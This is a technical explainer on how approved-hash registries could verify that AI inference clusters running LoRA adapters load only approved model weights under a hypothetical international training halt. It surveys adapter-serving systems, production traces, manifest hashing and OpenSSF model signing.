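# Approved-Hash Registries for AI Inference Clusters That Swap Models and Adapters

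## Why a halt on training would need a list of approved models

An approved-hash registry is a list of digital fingerprints, one for each artificial intelligence (AI) model that a set of computers may run. Software on those computers would compare each model with the list before loading it, and an outside inspector could later check that nothing else had run. Researchers studying how rival states might verify an AI agreement have sketched several versions of the idea. No such registry is known to be in use.

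In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, step by step until the output improves. In inference, the finished model answers requests and its weights stay fixed. Both run on the same accelerators, chips built for large matrix calculations, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs).

### The inference-only rule

Suppose several states agree to halt the training of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) but let inference continue, so hospitals, banks and software firms keep the AI services they already use. Each operator, the party that runs a cluster of servers and must show compliance, declares which hardware it uses for inference. On that hardware it may run only models that existed when the halt began and that the states have approved. An outside verifier checks the operator's claims.

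Earlier work on verification concentrated on detecting forbidden training directly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten methods for detecting unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs, such as those above an agreed number of arithmetic operations. Several of these methods, including satellite imagery and energy monitoring, might expose a hidden data centre, but they cannot show which model a declared one is running.

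Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that it would be enough for a verifier to measure only how much hardware is training and how much is serving. A state that cheats covertly can keep those totals plausible, and they reveal little about which models it has built or used. The UN's *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a short advisory brief, includes the split between training and serving among the properties that inspectors could verify now or in the near future.

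Throttling the network is a more physical approach. Large training runs spread one job over thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, while inference needs a much smaller group of chips and sends out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggested small pods of well-connected chips with very low-bandwidth links between the pods, and they rated the feasibility as high. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, cite Scher and Thiergart's calculation that making training about a hundred times harder, even allowing for better distributed training methods, would require limiting the links to around one megabit per second. At that speed, a model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, would take about 13 days to arrive. An operator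 who changes models would need a second, faster path for weights, and the verifier would want to know exactly what travels along it.

A list of approved models would also remove part of the reward for cheating, because a state that trained a new model in secret could not then use it on declared inference hardware. It could still use the model on undeclared hardware, which a registry does not address. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking that declared uses comply from showing that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. They argue that, whatever the rule, much of the work is identifying which models, data and code an operator ran so that someone can test them, and a registry would help with that identification.

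### Weights, adapters and digests

An operator stores a model's weights as files and copies them into accelerator memory before the model can answer requests. Many customers want a version suited to their own task, but a full copy for each would use a great deal of memory. Developers therefore often keep one large shared set of weights, called the base model, and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each purpose. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation).

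Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, or tables of numbers. LoRA leaves such a matrix, W, untouched and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

If W has m rows and n columns, then A has r rows and n columns, and B has m rows and r columns. The developer chooses the rank r, a small number that is often 8 or 16. The constant α sets how strongly the adapter acts, and W′ is the adapted model's effective weight matrix.

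A W of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. With r = 16, A and B hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter needs 131,072, or about 0.8% of the original. At two bytes per number, an adapter that covers 128 such matrices takes about 34 megabytes, while a base model with seven billion weights takes 14 gigabytes.

The product B · A still has the full 4,096 by 4,096 shape, so a small adapter can change every number in W. An adapter can therefore change the system's behaviour without altering the base model's files, and a registry that listed only base models would not detect the change.

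The fingerprint on the list is a digest, the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function. The widely used SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same digest. Changing a single byte gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files that share one. A verifier can't work back from the digest to the weights, so a company could give its digests to a foreign inspector and still keep its model secret.

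The registry is the maintained record of approved digests with their conditions, dates and status. An allowlist is the subset of those digests that a particular machine may load at a particular time.

### Attestation

A list of approved models is useful only if something trustworthy compares it with what the machine loads. The operator controls the machine, however, and software under the operator's control can report whatever the operator likes.

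Attestation is the standard engineering solution. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, protected circuitry computes digests of the software the machine has loaded and signs them with a key that traces back to that secret. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificates. The signed statement can also cover data, including model weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor that shields its contents from the machine's owner, can produce such statements.

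Scher and Thiergart think TEEs, which Nvidia offers on its GPUs as "Confidential Computing", could help show that the deployed code and weights are the ones evaluators tested. They add that existing AI chips may not withstand a well-resourced state. Cankaya is more pessimistic and thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to keep out foreign governments or to resist their own. His design therefore relies on devices that record network traffic and on re-running a sample of the work.

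### What researchers have proposed

Cankaya's paper contains the most direct statement of a whitelisting rule. It offers five example rules that the United States, China and others might agree on. One would require developers to commit cryptographically to every checkpoint (a snapshot of the weights saved during training) by lodging a digest of it, but not the weights themselves, with at least one independent governing body. Another would require approval of every AI system before deployment, even if it is deployed only inside the company that built it. Approval might depend on passing a standard set of evaluations, which the parties could revise as evaluations improve.

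He wrote these rules for a world where development may continue under restraint, so his whitelist would grow as new models passed. Under a halt, the list would begin as a closed set, and the checkpoint rule would matter more. If developers submitted the digests of all their checkpoints on the first day, the verifier would have a dated inventory of what existed. A model found later with no matching digest would be either new or concealed, and the operator would have to explain which.

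Cankaya regards the covert use of approved models for forbidden purposes as the hardest violation to catch. He argues that a system that could detect it could also detect unapproved models and hidden training. The paper is a working draft, though, and he asks readers to point out errors.

Scher and Thiergart described a system in which an international authority would certify operations as specific as inference with Llama 70B (an openly available model from Meta) on a DGX H100 server (a standard Nvidia machine). The authority would issue the GPU code for each operation, and the chips would run nothing else. They rated this as medium feasibility and two to five years away. They rated the reverse approach, a list of forbidden operations such as backpropagation (the calculation that works out how to adjust weights in training), as low feasibility and two to fifteen years away. Backpropagation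 is mathematically similar to permitted operations, and they concede that blocking it may be impossible. This is a fair argument for listing what is allowed instead. However, their allow list certifies code for a named model and leaves open how a chip would establish that the weights it receives are that model's. A registry of digests would have to provide that check.

Harack and colleagues supply several of the missing pieces, in an appendix and briefly:

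- A model registry would store each model's fingerprint along with its maker, its evaluations and their results, and the computation that went into it, including any earlier models its developers used as inputs.
- Model-specific inference licensing would unlock a chip's full power only when the operator presents a valid licence together with the exact package of code and settings that the licence covers.
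- Fingerprint attestation would show that a given model is in a chip's memory at a given moment. The verifier would send a random challenge that only a chip already holding the model could answer in time, with a ceiling of perhaps 50 milliseconds. Loading a different model takes seconds at least, so a cheating chip would answer too late. Nobody has designed the challenge yet.
- A tenancy ledger would record, in memory that survives a power cut, the fingerprint and time of every model load. An inspector could read it on site or remotely.

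The ledger comes closest to handling a cluster that changes models all day. The paper proposing it leaves open whether anyone can secure it without relying on the chip's own private key, which again raises the question of trust in the manufacturer. The paper judges that states could not verify compliance with wider rules on what data centres compute today, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

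### What governments have agreed

Governments have moved quickly on AI in 2026, but not towards a halt on training. In July, 29 countries signed a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

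The most detailed text is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed on 9 November. The signatories promise common evaluation standards and a public repository of non-sensitive evaluation findings. Developers undertake to build mechanisms that can shut their models down, including during training. They also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a way of editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Such an edit would change the digest, but the declaration does not require anyone to register models or weights. It is also not binding, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* The US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed at its launch, according to BetaKit's *Government of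 Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

Those two governments matter most for any halt, and their talks are at a much earlier stage. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In mid-November their planned channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was still not working (VOA, 2026, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). After the two presidents met that month, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included the point (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

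Judging by published texts and press coverage, no international agreement requires anyone to register models or weights as of the start of December 2026, and no official proposal for one has appeared in reporting on these talks. A bill in Congress or a domestic rule in the European Union or China might require registration, but that alone would not let one state see what is on another's machines.

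### A fixed list and a changing cluster

Certifying one named model on one type of server works for a machine that runs the same model for months. The verifier approves a digest, the machine loads the weights once, and an occasional check confirms that they are still loaded. But operators of commercial clusters replace models as demand shifts. They also keep many adapters for one base model, move them in and out of memory, and often serve several in the same batch of requests.

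Customers who fine-tune models also keep creating new adapters, whose digests no authority has seen. A halt on frontier training might well permit this, because Baker and colleagues limit their scope to thousands of AI chips running for months, and training a typical LoRA adapter takes a tiny fraction of that. It could then be legal to make an adapter but illegal to load it on declared hardware until somebody approved it. The parties would have to decide whether to approve each adapter individually, approve whole classes of them under conditions, or forbid new ones and accept the commercial cost.

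The checks also get harder, because a timed challenge has to match whatever model the chip holds at that instant and a ledger of every load grows quickly. Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, because he expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on the cost.

He also raises the problem of innocent mismatches. A mismatched digest does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a random bit flip, and he warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. If the registry lagged a few hours behind a busy cluster, operators who had done nothing wrong would produce such mismatches all day.

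## How serving clusters swap models and adapters

An operator can add an adapter to a running service, copy it in and out of accelerator memory hundreds of times a day and then delete it, without restarting a server. Very few of these operations bring new weights into the cluster. Whether a registry could keep up depends on which operations count under an agreement.

### One request for a rarely used adapter

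Suppose a law firm uses a LoRA adapter a few times a week to summarise contracts in the firm's own format. A cloud company hosts the adapter on a cluster of servers that all run the same base model. Each server has main memory, called host memory, and its accelerators have their own smaller, much faster memory. The base model stays in accelerator memory. The adapter hasn't run for days, so the only copy is a file in the cloud company's storage system.

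When a request arrives with a prompt and an adapter's name, the cluster's scheduler sends it to a server with spare capacity. If the adapter is in neither host memory nor accelerator memory, the server fetches the file over the network and unpacks it in host memory. It then copies the adapter's two thin matrices, A and B, to the accelerator over PCIe, the link between a server's processor and its accelerators.

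The accelerator keeps serving other customers while the law firm's adapter loads. A language model writes one token (about three-quarters of an English word) at a time, and at each step the accelerator produces the next token for every request in a batch. Batching makes the service affordable. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that, with short texts, a step took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 milliseconds for 32. The law firm's request joins the batch at the first step after its adapter arrives.

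From then on, in every layer the adapter modifies, the accelerator multiplies that request's data by the base matrix W, as it does for other requests, and separately by A and B, then adds the results. It also stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with each token, leaving less accelerator memory for adapters.

Once the summary is complete, the server frees the cache and can evict the adapter, meaning overwrite it in accelerator memory, when another request needs the room. The copy in host memory usually lasts longer. If the firm sends another contract to the same server a minute later, the server may need to repeat only the short PCIe copy. After a week without requests from the firm, the host copy is probably gone too, and the server must load the adapter from storage again.

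### Punica and S-LoRA

This routine goes back to two research systems from 2023. Before them, an operator could build a complete adapted model for each customer. *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested that approach on an 80-gigabyte GPU with Llama-7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights. The GPU could serve five adapted copies, at a quarter of the speed of the S-LoRA system, but ran out of memory in the next test, with 100.

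Punica's contribution was a way to calculate with many adapters at once. For a request with data x that uses adapter k, a layer must work out

y = W · x + (α/r) · Bₖ · (Aₖ · x)

Every request in the batch shares W, so the GPU computes the first term for all of them in one large multiplication. The second term differs by customer. Chen and colleagues wrote a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, that groups the requests by adapter, gathers each group's matrices from wherever they are in memory, and processes all the groups in one operation. The kernel runs twice per layer, first shrinking each request's data from, say, 4,096 numbers to 16, then expanding it back to 4,096.

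"Punica: Multi-Tenant LoRA Serving" reports almost no difference in speed between batches that used one adapter and batches that used many. On the same hardware, Punica served 12 times as many requests as the leading systems of the time and added two milliseconds per token. Much of the gap arose because those systems treated every adapted model as a separate model.

Chen and colleagues reported that copying an adapter from host to GPU memory took about 50 microseconds per layer, or two milliseconds for the whole adapter. One step of text generation took around 30 milliseconds, so an adapter could load while the GPU ran the previous step. They decided that a more elaborate loading method was unnecessary.

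Punica also moves requests between GPUs. When a GPU runs out of room for its key-value cache, the scheduler cancels the newest request there and restarts it on another GPU, which reprocesses the prompt and the text generated so far. The second GPU must also load the request's adapter if it doesn't already hold it, so one request can cause two adapter loads.

S-LoRA deals mainly with memory. It keeps every adapter in host memory and copies to the GPU only those that the running batch needs. Adapters vary in size because developers choose different ranks, and key-value caches vary with the length of the text. Loading and deleting such uneven blocks soon leaves gaps too small to use. S-LoRA therefore stores both in one shared pool of equal pages, a method called unified paging. Each page holds one vector of the model's hidden size (4,096 numbers for Llama-7B), so a cache for 500 tokens takes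 500 pages and an adapter matrix of rank 16 takes 16.

S-LoRA scatters the pieces of an adapter among pieces of customers' conversations in the GPU's memory, so an inspector who examined that memory would not find the adapter as one block laid out like the original file. S-LoRA has its own kernels for computing with scattered pages and with adapters of different ranks in the same batch, known as heterogeneous batching. It also uses the queue of waiting requests to fetch their adapters in advance.

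S-LoRA completed 8.05 requests per second on one GPU with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a loss of about 5%. The extra work levels off because the number of requests that fit in the running batch limits how many adapters it uses, however many more wait in host memory. The test used artificial traffic, five-minute runs and adapters of the same small rank, but it shows that one GPU can draw on thousands of adapters within minutes. A registry has to be designed for that case.

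According to *Chameleon* (2024), a paper on caching adapters, both systems discard an adapter as soon as the requests using it end, because they treat GPU memory as too valuable to hold idle adapters. A popular adapter may therefore be copied from host memory to the GPU many times.

### What current engines do

The method is now part of standard software such as vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine. An operator can list adapters by name and file location at start-up, and customers then request an adapter as they would any other model. Settings limit how many adapters the engine uses in one batch and how many it holds in host memory. vLLM's documentation also describes loading and unloading adapters while the server runs. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM's kernels for serving several adapters still derive from Punica's.

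SGLang, another open-source engine, works similarly. Its *LoRA Serving* documentation lists a default of eight adapters per batch. Operators can choose an eviction policy, cap the number of adapters in host memory, and have the engine copy adapters while the GPU computes.

Nvidia's Dynamo software runs above these engines and coordinates many servers. According to Nvidia's *LoRA Adapters* guide, Dynamo can load adapters from a local disk, cloud storage or Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, without restarting. It keeps a local copy of what it downloads. The guide lists vLLM as fully supported, SGLang as in progress and TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own engine, as not yet supported.

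The example command for loading an adapter gives a name, "customer-support-lora", and a storage address, but no digest. If somebody replaced the file at that address without changing the name, a server with a local copy of the old file might keep using it. Two servers could then run different weights under the same name, even if nobody intended to deceive anyone.

Serving many adapters in one batch still slows each step. When Li and colleagues raised the number of distinct adapters in a batch of 256 requests from 8 to 128, the median time per step rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds on a model with three billion weights. They traced part of the increase to the kernel, which reserves a full batch's worth of work for each adapter, even one that serves only a few requests.

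The LoRazor prototype applies the adapter while reading the prompt and generating the first part of the reply, then drops it and lets the base model finish. Across two models and four kinds of task, LoRazor handled up to three times as many requests as vLLM, and accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points on average. Some tasks lost considerably more accuracy when LoRazor dropped the adapter early. If operators adopted this technique, it could complicate a verifier's records, because two sets of effective weights would produce a single reply and a log of loads would not show where in the reply the switch happened.

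Prefetching loads adapters before customers request them, so a wrong forecast leaves a log entry for an adapter that nobody used. In *Predictive-LoRA*, Ni, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to forecast which adapters customers would want next. The median delay when an adapter was missing from the GPU was 22 milliseconds, compared with 68 under S-LoRA. The experiment used synthetic adapters and traffic records from ordinary cloud functions, so it is still unclear how well such forecasts would work on real adapter traffic.

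### Merging an adapter into the base model

An operator can also add the adapter to the base weights in advance. The server calculates the merged matrix W′ once and then uses it like an ordinary model's weights. Each token needs one multiplication per layer, with nothing extra for the adapter. The original LoRA method worked this way.

However, a model merged with one adapter can serve only that adapter's customers. In *Block-Diagonal LoRA for Eliminating Communication Overhead in Tensor Parallel LoRA Serving*, Wang, Kübler and colleagues (2025) give the two standard reasons against merging when customers want different adapters: changing the merged adapter takes time, and requests for different adapters can no longer share a batch. In tests by Sheng and colleagues, merging was faster with a single adapter but slower with more than two, mostly because the GPU was partly idle during the changes.

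Real traffic is often lopsided, and a server may receive requests almost entirely for one adapter for minutes at a time. In *dLoRA*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a system that merges adapters into the base model and unmerges them as the mix of requests changes. They found that the separate adapter calculation took 38.9% as long as the base calculation, an overhead worth avoiding when most requests use the same adapter.

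Whether merging saves time depends on how long the rush lasts. In an example from Wu and colleagues, changing modes takes 100 milliseconds, and each step takes 100 milliseconds unmerged or 50 merged. Three steps therefore take 300 milliseconds unmerged and 250 with merging, including the mode change. Two steps take 200 milliseconds either way, and a single step takes 50 milliseconds longer with merging.

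dLoRA compares the number of waiting requests for the most popular adapter with the size of the batch it would otherwise run. Above one threshold it merges, and below another it returns to separate calculation. The system adjusts both thresholds from recent experience. It also gives credits to adapters whose customers have had to wait, so that a popular adapter cannot shut out the others indefinitely. In tests on 32 GPUs, dLoRA's average delay was up to 1.8 times lower than S-LoRA's. The researchers took the timing of requests from Microsoft Azure's records of cloud functions, so this too is evidence from simulated adapter traffic.

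Merging an adapter into a base model can change the weights in accelerator memory without any new file arriving. The merged matrix matches neither the base model's file nor the adapter's, which affects what a registry entry has to identify. Merging also happens inside the GPU, after any check on files loaded from storage.

### Swapping whole models

An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Serving a different base model requires a different set of large files in accelerator memory. Wu and colleagues report that Llama-2-70B takes up 132 gigabytes. Adapters are far smaller, and their size depends on their rank and the layers they cover. Ni and colleagues, who adapted only two matrices in each layer, report about 13 megabytes at rank 8 and over 100 at rank 64.

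The wait is longest when the server starts with nothing in memory, which engineers call a cold start. Serverless services shut down idle copies of a model and start new ones when requests arrive. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on these systems, puts their cold starts at tens of seconds to minutes, because the server has to move gigabytes of weights and other working data across the network and PCIe. A server that reads at one gigabyte per second needs more than two minutes to load Llama-2-70B before it can answer a request.

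Operators therefore have good reason to keep base models in place and swap adapters instead. When they do swap a whole model, the customer already faces a long wait and would hardly notice a check that added a second. Punica copies an adapter in two milliseconds, so a one-second check would take 500 times as long as the copy.

### A thousand adapters at "Company X"

There is less evidence from working services than from laboratories. One source, *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025), analyses a week of traffic, from 22 to 29 October 2025, at a firm it calls Company X. The paper does not identify the firm, although most of its authors work at Microsoft.

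Company X had over a thousand adapters in production, spread unevenly over its base models. For a model it calls Model A, in one region, five adapters received 72.4% of all requests, and each of the others received well under 1%. Demand for the top five followed different patterns over the week. One had a daily cycle, and another was steady until demand jumped towards the end. Customers' data also had to stay within set regions, so the company could not even out the load by sending requests to any region with spare capacity.

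Jaiswal and colleagues suggest that the few busy adapters could be merged into the base model on their own servers, while the rest share servers. Operators must still choose which adapters go on which shared servers. An adapter for a model with 200 billion weights might take two gigabytes, so each server that kept all 500 adapters in a set of that size would need a terabyte of host memory for them.

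LoRAServe keeps each adapter on at least one server and redistributes adapters at regular intervals as demand changes. When a server first needs an adapter it lacks, it fetches the adapter from another server over a fast network that connects the GPUs directly, then saves a copy in its host memory. If the adapter is no longer assigned to the server it came from after a redistribution, LoRAServe deletes it there.

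An adapter sent from one server's GPU to another's doesn't pass through storage, so a check placed only where files leave storage would miss it. Each receiving server would have to check the adapter itself or have some proof that the sender had done so.

LoRAServe handled up to twice as many requests as S-LoRA within the same limits on delay. That result comes from a different record, which covers eight hours and about 250,000 requests to five adapters. The researchers relabelled the requests to imitate 50, 100 and 200 adapters, and ran most tests on four servers and the largest on twelve. The speed figures therefore come from an experiment much smaller than Company X's deployment of a thousand adapters.

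### Alibaba's image service

The other large record comes from a commercial image-generation service run by Alibaba and covers 24 days, from 15 November to 8 December 2024. In *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (September 2026), Zhang, Liao and colleagues found 874 distinct adapters and 86 base models in it.

Of 68,195 processing records, 22.3% loaded at least one adapter and 1.6% loaded several, up to six for a single image. When an image uses several adapters, the effective weights depend on the combination, which further complicates a registry entry. The five most popular adapters accounted for 19.7% of all adapter uses, and half of the adapters appeared five times or fewer. Use was much less concentrated in the top adapters than at Company X, though one figure covers a whole service and the other a single model in a single region.

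Loading took far longer here than in the language-model experiments. The mean over 27,415 loads was 4.4 seconds, and 1% took more than 8.2 seconds. According to Zhang and colleagues, a typical adapter in such a service is several megabytes. PCIe can transfer that in about a millisecond, so most of the 4.4 seconds must be spent on something else, perhaps fetching the file or merging the adapter into the model. Jobs with one adapter averaged 39.2 seconds, compared with 23.6 seconds for jobs with none, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to loading and merging.

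| What the server loads | Time | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a Llama 2 model, from host memory | About 2 milliseconds | Chen and colleagues, for a fast PCIe link |
| Rank-64 adapter for Llama2-7B, from host memory | 28–45 milliseconds | Ni and colleagues, laboratory server |
| Adapter in Alibaba's image service | 4.4 seconds on average | Zhang and colleagues, production records |
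| Whole model, cold start in a serverless cloud | Tens of seconds to minutes | Noor and colleagues, survey of research |

Zhang and colleagues ranked base models by how many requests they received in an hour, then compared the top ten with the top ten 12 hours later. On average, 54.5% of the original ten had dropped out. The models that replaced them were not necessarily new, and the figure does not directly measure turnover among adapters.

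Zhang and colleagues suspect that adapters turn over at least as quickly as base models, but they cannot confirm this because of how Alibaba released the data. One file gives the time and base model of each request but not the adapters. Another lists the adapters without times, and the rows of the two files cannot be matched.

Over longer periods the set of base models was steadier. By Zhang and colleagues' measure of similarity, the models active in consecutive weeks overlapped by about 70%. Of the 86 models, 17 were active on at least 18 of the 24 days, and 20 on no more than two. Zhang and colleagues studied a single cluster at one company for less than a month, and they warn against applying the numbers to other services.

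### Three rates that a regime should keep apart

People who write rules about "loading a model" could have any of three events in mind, and these happen at very different speeds.

The slowest is the creation of new base models and adapters. Each needs a decision about whether to approve it, and one decision can serve every machine. The traces give little evidence of how often this happens. Sheng and colleagues wrote in 2023 that people had already made hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters for language and image models. Jaiswal and colleagues report how many adapters Company X had, but not how many it added that week. The closest evidence is from Zhang and colleagues, who counted 874 adapters in the Alibaba data. An earlier analysis counted 705, and they attribute the increase to growth in the service. That would mean 169 new adapters, but the two teams may have counted differently.

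First admission to a particular machine happens more often than approval, because one approved file may go to many servers. A cluster with 1,000 adapters, each on three servers, needs 3,000 admissions to get started and another each time the scheduler moves an adapter to a new server. If a server deletes an adapter and later fetches it again, it has to check the new copy. None of these events requires a new approval, because the digest is already on the list.

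Swaps between host and accelerator memory can be far more frequent. In the S-LoRA test with 2,000 adapters, one GPU completed 7.61 requests a second. If every request had needed an adapter that was not yet on the GPU, there would have been about 657,000 swaps a day. The actual number would be lower, because several requests in a batch often use the same popular adapter. The server would have admitted each adapter only once, for a total of 2,000 admissions, and nobody would have created a new adapter. Alibaba's data contain only about 1,100 load operations a day, though they may not cover every request to the service.

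The size of the tenancy ledger, Harack and colleagues' proposed record of every model load, depends on what counts as a load. If every swap counts, one busy GPU could generate up to 657,000 entries a day, or about 26 megabytes at 40 bytes each (32 for a SHA-256 digest and 8 for the time). If only first admissions to host memory count, the day's entries for the same GPU fit in 80 kilobytes. The shorter ledger is enough only if nobody can alter the copy in host memory between its admission and its later transfers to the accelerator.

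## What a registry entry must identify

A verifier who reads one line of the ledger months later must be able to tell from its digest exactly what the machine was running. The digest of a single weights file is not enough, because a large model is split across several files, and some of the files that affect its output contain no weights. Operators also convert weights before using them, and an adapter adds more files and a setting for how strongly it is applied.

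### From many files to one digest

Hugging Face recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 gigabytes, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), so a 140-gigabyte model has about seven weight files. The model also comes with a configuration file, which describes its structure, and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbered tokens that the model reads.

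Users can mix and match separately signed files, as Red Hat points out. If a registry stores a separate digest for each file, an operator could pair the weights of one approved version with the tokenizer of another, and every file would pass although nobody had approved the pair.

A manifest, which lists every file with its digest, closes this gap if the approval covers the whole list. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting the configuration file of a small IBM model made verification fail, even though the weights were intact. The check should also fail when a directory contains files that the manifest doesn't list.

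To refer to the whole manifest by one digest, an operator can hash the digests together in pairs until only one is left. This arrangement is a Merkle tree, and the last digest is its root. For a model with four files, where h₁ to h₄ are the digests of each file with its name, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end, the root is

R = H( H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄) )

Changing any file changes R. Someone with only the first file can check it against R by hashing it and asking for two other digests, h₂ and H(h₃ ‖ h₄).

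The tree offers little advantage over hashing the plain list of digests when there are few pieces. If an operator divides a 140-gigabyte model into one-gigabyte pieces, the full list takes about 4.5 kilobytes, which is small enough to send whole. With one-megabyte pieces, the list grows to 4.5 megabytes, but the proof for any single piece needs at most 18 digests, or 576 bytes. These short proofs would suit a server that holds only part of a model. In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) use hash trees like this so that a machine can recheck only the layers that changed in an update.

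### What else determines the output

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service that runs one private adapter inside a TEE on an Intel processor. They write the computation that the parties approve as

y = Generate(W₀, ΔW, x; θ)

Here x is the customer's input, W₀ is the public base model, ΔW is the adapter's change to it, and θ covers the tokenizer, the numerical precision and the settings for choosing each next token. Li, Ma and Yan argue that approval must cover the public parts as well as the private adapter, because a different base model or tokenizer changes what the adapter does.

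The scaling factor is easy to overlook. Hugging Face's PEFT library, a standard tool for training adapters, saves the matrices A and B in one file and the constant α in a separate configuration file. For an adapter with r = 16 and α = 32, the multiplier α/r is 2. If somebody edits α to 320, the adapter acts ten times as strongly, but the digest of the weights file stays the same. Another setting in the configuration file divides α by the square root of r instead of r, which would raise the multiplier from 2 to 8.

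Customers sometimes set an adapter's strength too. The records that Zhang and colleagues analysed from Alibaba's image service include a scale for each adapter in each request. An entry for such a service needs a permitted range because no single value would fit every request.

The chat template is a short program that arranges instructions and messages into the format the model learned in training. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on the supply chain for converted models, cites research on backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off) that attackers place in the template without changing the weights. Some serving engines can also lower the weights' precision from 16 bits to 8 as they load them, so the file matches its digest but the numbers in accelerator memory differ from those in the file.

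The number of these items an entry must specify depends on what approval means. If a model qualifies simply because it existed when the halt began, the entry needs little more than the digests of its weights, and a new chat template hardly matters. If approval rests on evaluations, as in one of Cankaya's example rules, a new template or a lower precision could make the results out of date. The entry should then specify both, although each template correction would then need a new approval. Settings such as the randomness of the next token are a poor fit for any registry, because customers choose them with each request.

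An adapter's entry must also name its base model by digest, because the adapter will load onto any model with matrices of the right shapes. Spoczynski and Melara write that verification has to cover both the base and the adapter and preserve a cryptographic link between them. They say the attestation systems of 2025 could not attest to the combination and still check its parts efficiently.

### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

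In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard for the manifest and its signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS file as containing a list of the model's files with a digest for each, an optional section for annotations, and one digital signature over the whole list. The publisher keeps the OMS file beside the model and doesn't have to alter the model's own files.

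A publisher can sign with an existing key or certificate, or log in through Sigstore, an open-source signing project that issues a short-lived certificate for the login identity and records the event in a public log. According to the reference software's documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the user's computer first checks the signature, then recomputes the digests and compares them with the signed list. The package listing still classed this version as alpha.

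Companies nevertheless use the format. Nvidia has shipped an OMS signature with every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, creates signatures when users upload models, according to Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF working group, in OpenSSF's podcast interview *Signing the Future* (2026).

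A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular identity signed exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since. CoSAI distinguishes such integrity claims from claims about how a model was made and claims about its properties, such as a test score. A signature doesn't guarantee that a model performs well or fairly, or show that anyone else has approved it. A developer who trained a forbidden model in secret could sign it correctly, so a registry would need a second signature from the authority that approves entries, and the machines would have to check the second signature.

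OMS also has gaps for adapters and converted models. Its software treats a model as a collection of files in a directory, with no dedicated field for an adapter's permitted base models or range of scales. As of July 2026, one signature file could hold only one kind of statement. Maruseac said his group was redesigning the format so a single file could also carry evaluation results, or a statement that model B is a quantised copy of model A.

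One proposal for the new version puts each signed statement on its own line. Maruseac objected that somebody could delete a line. In a registry, that line might be the one restricting the model's use, so the authority would have to sign the statements as a single set.

### Files derived from an approved model

Operators seldom run a model in the form its developer released. They quantise it, rounding each weight to fewer bits, which can shrink a 140-gigabyte model to 70 or 35 gigabytes. They shard it, splitting its matrices across several accelerators. Some serving software compiles the weights and code into a package for one type of chip. Merging an adapter into the base produces another set of weights. All these versions have new digests, and nobody can tell from a digest which model the files came from.

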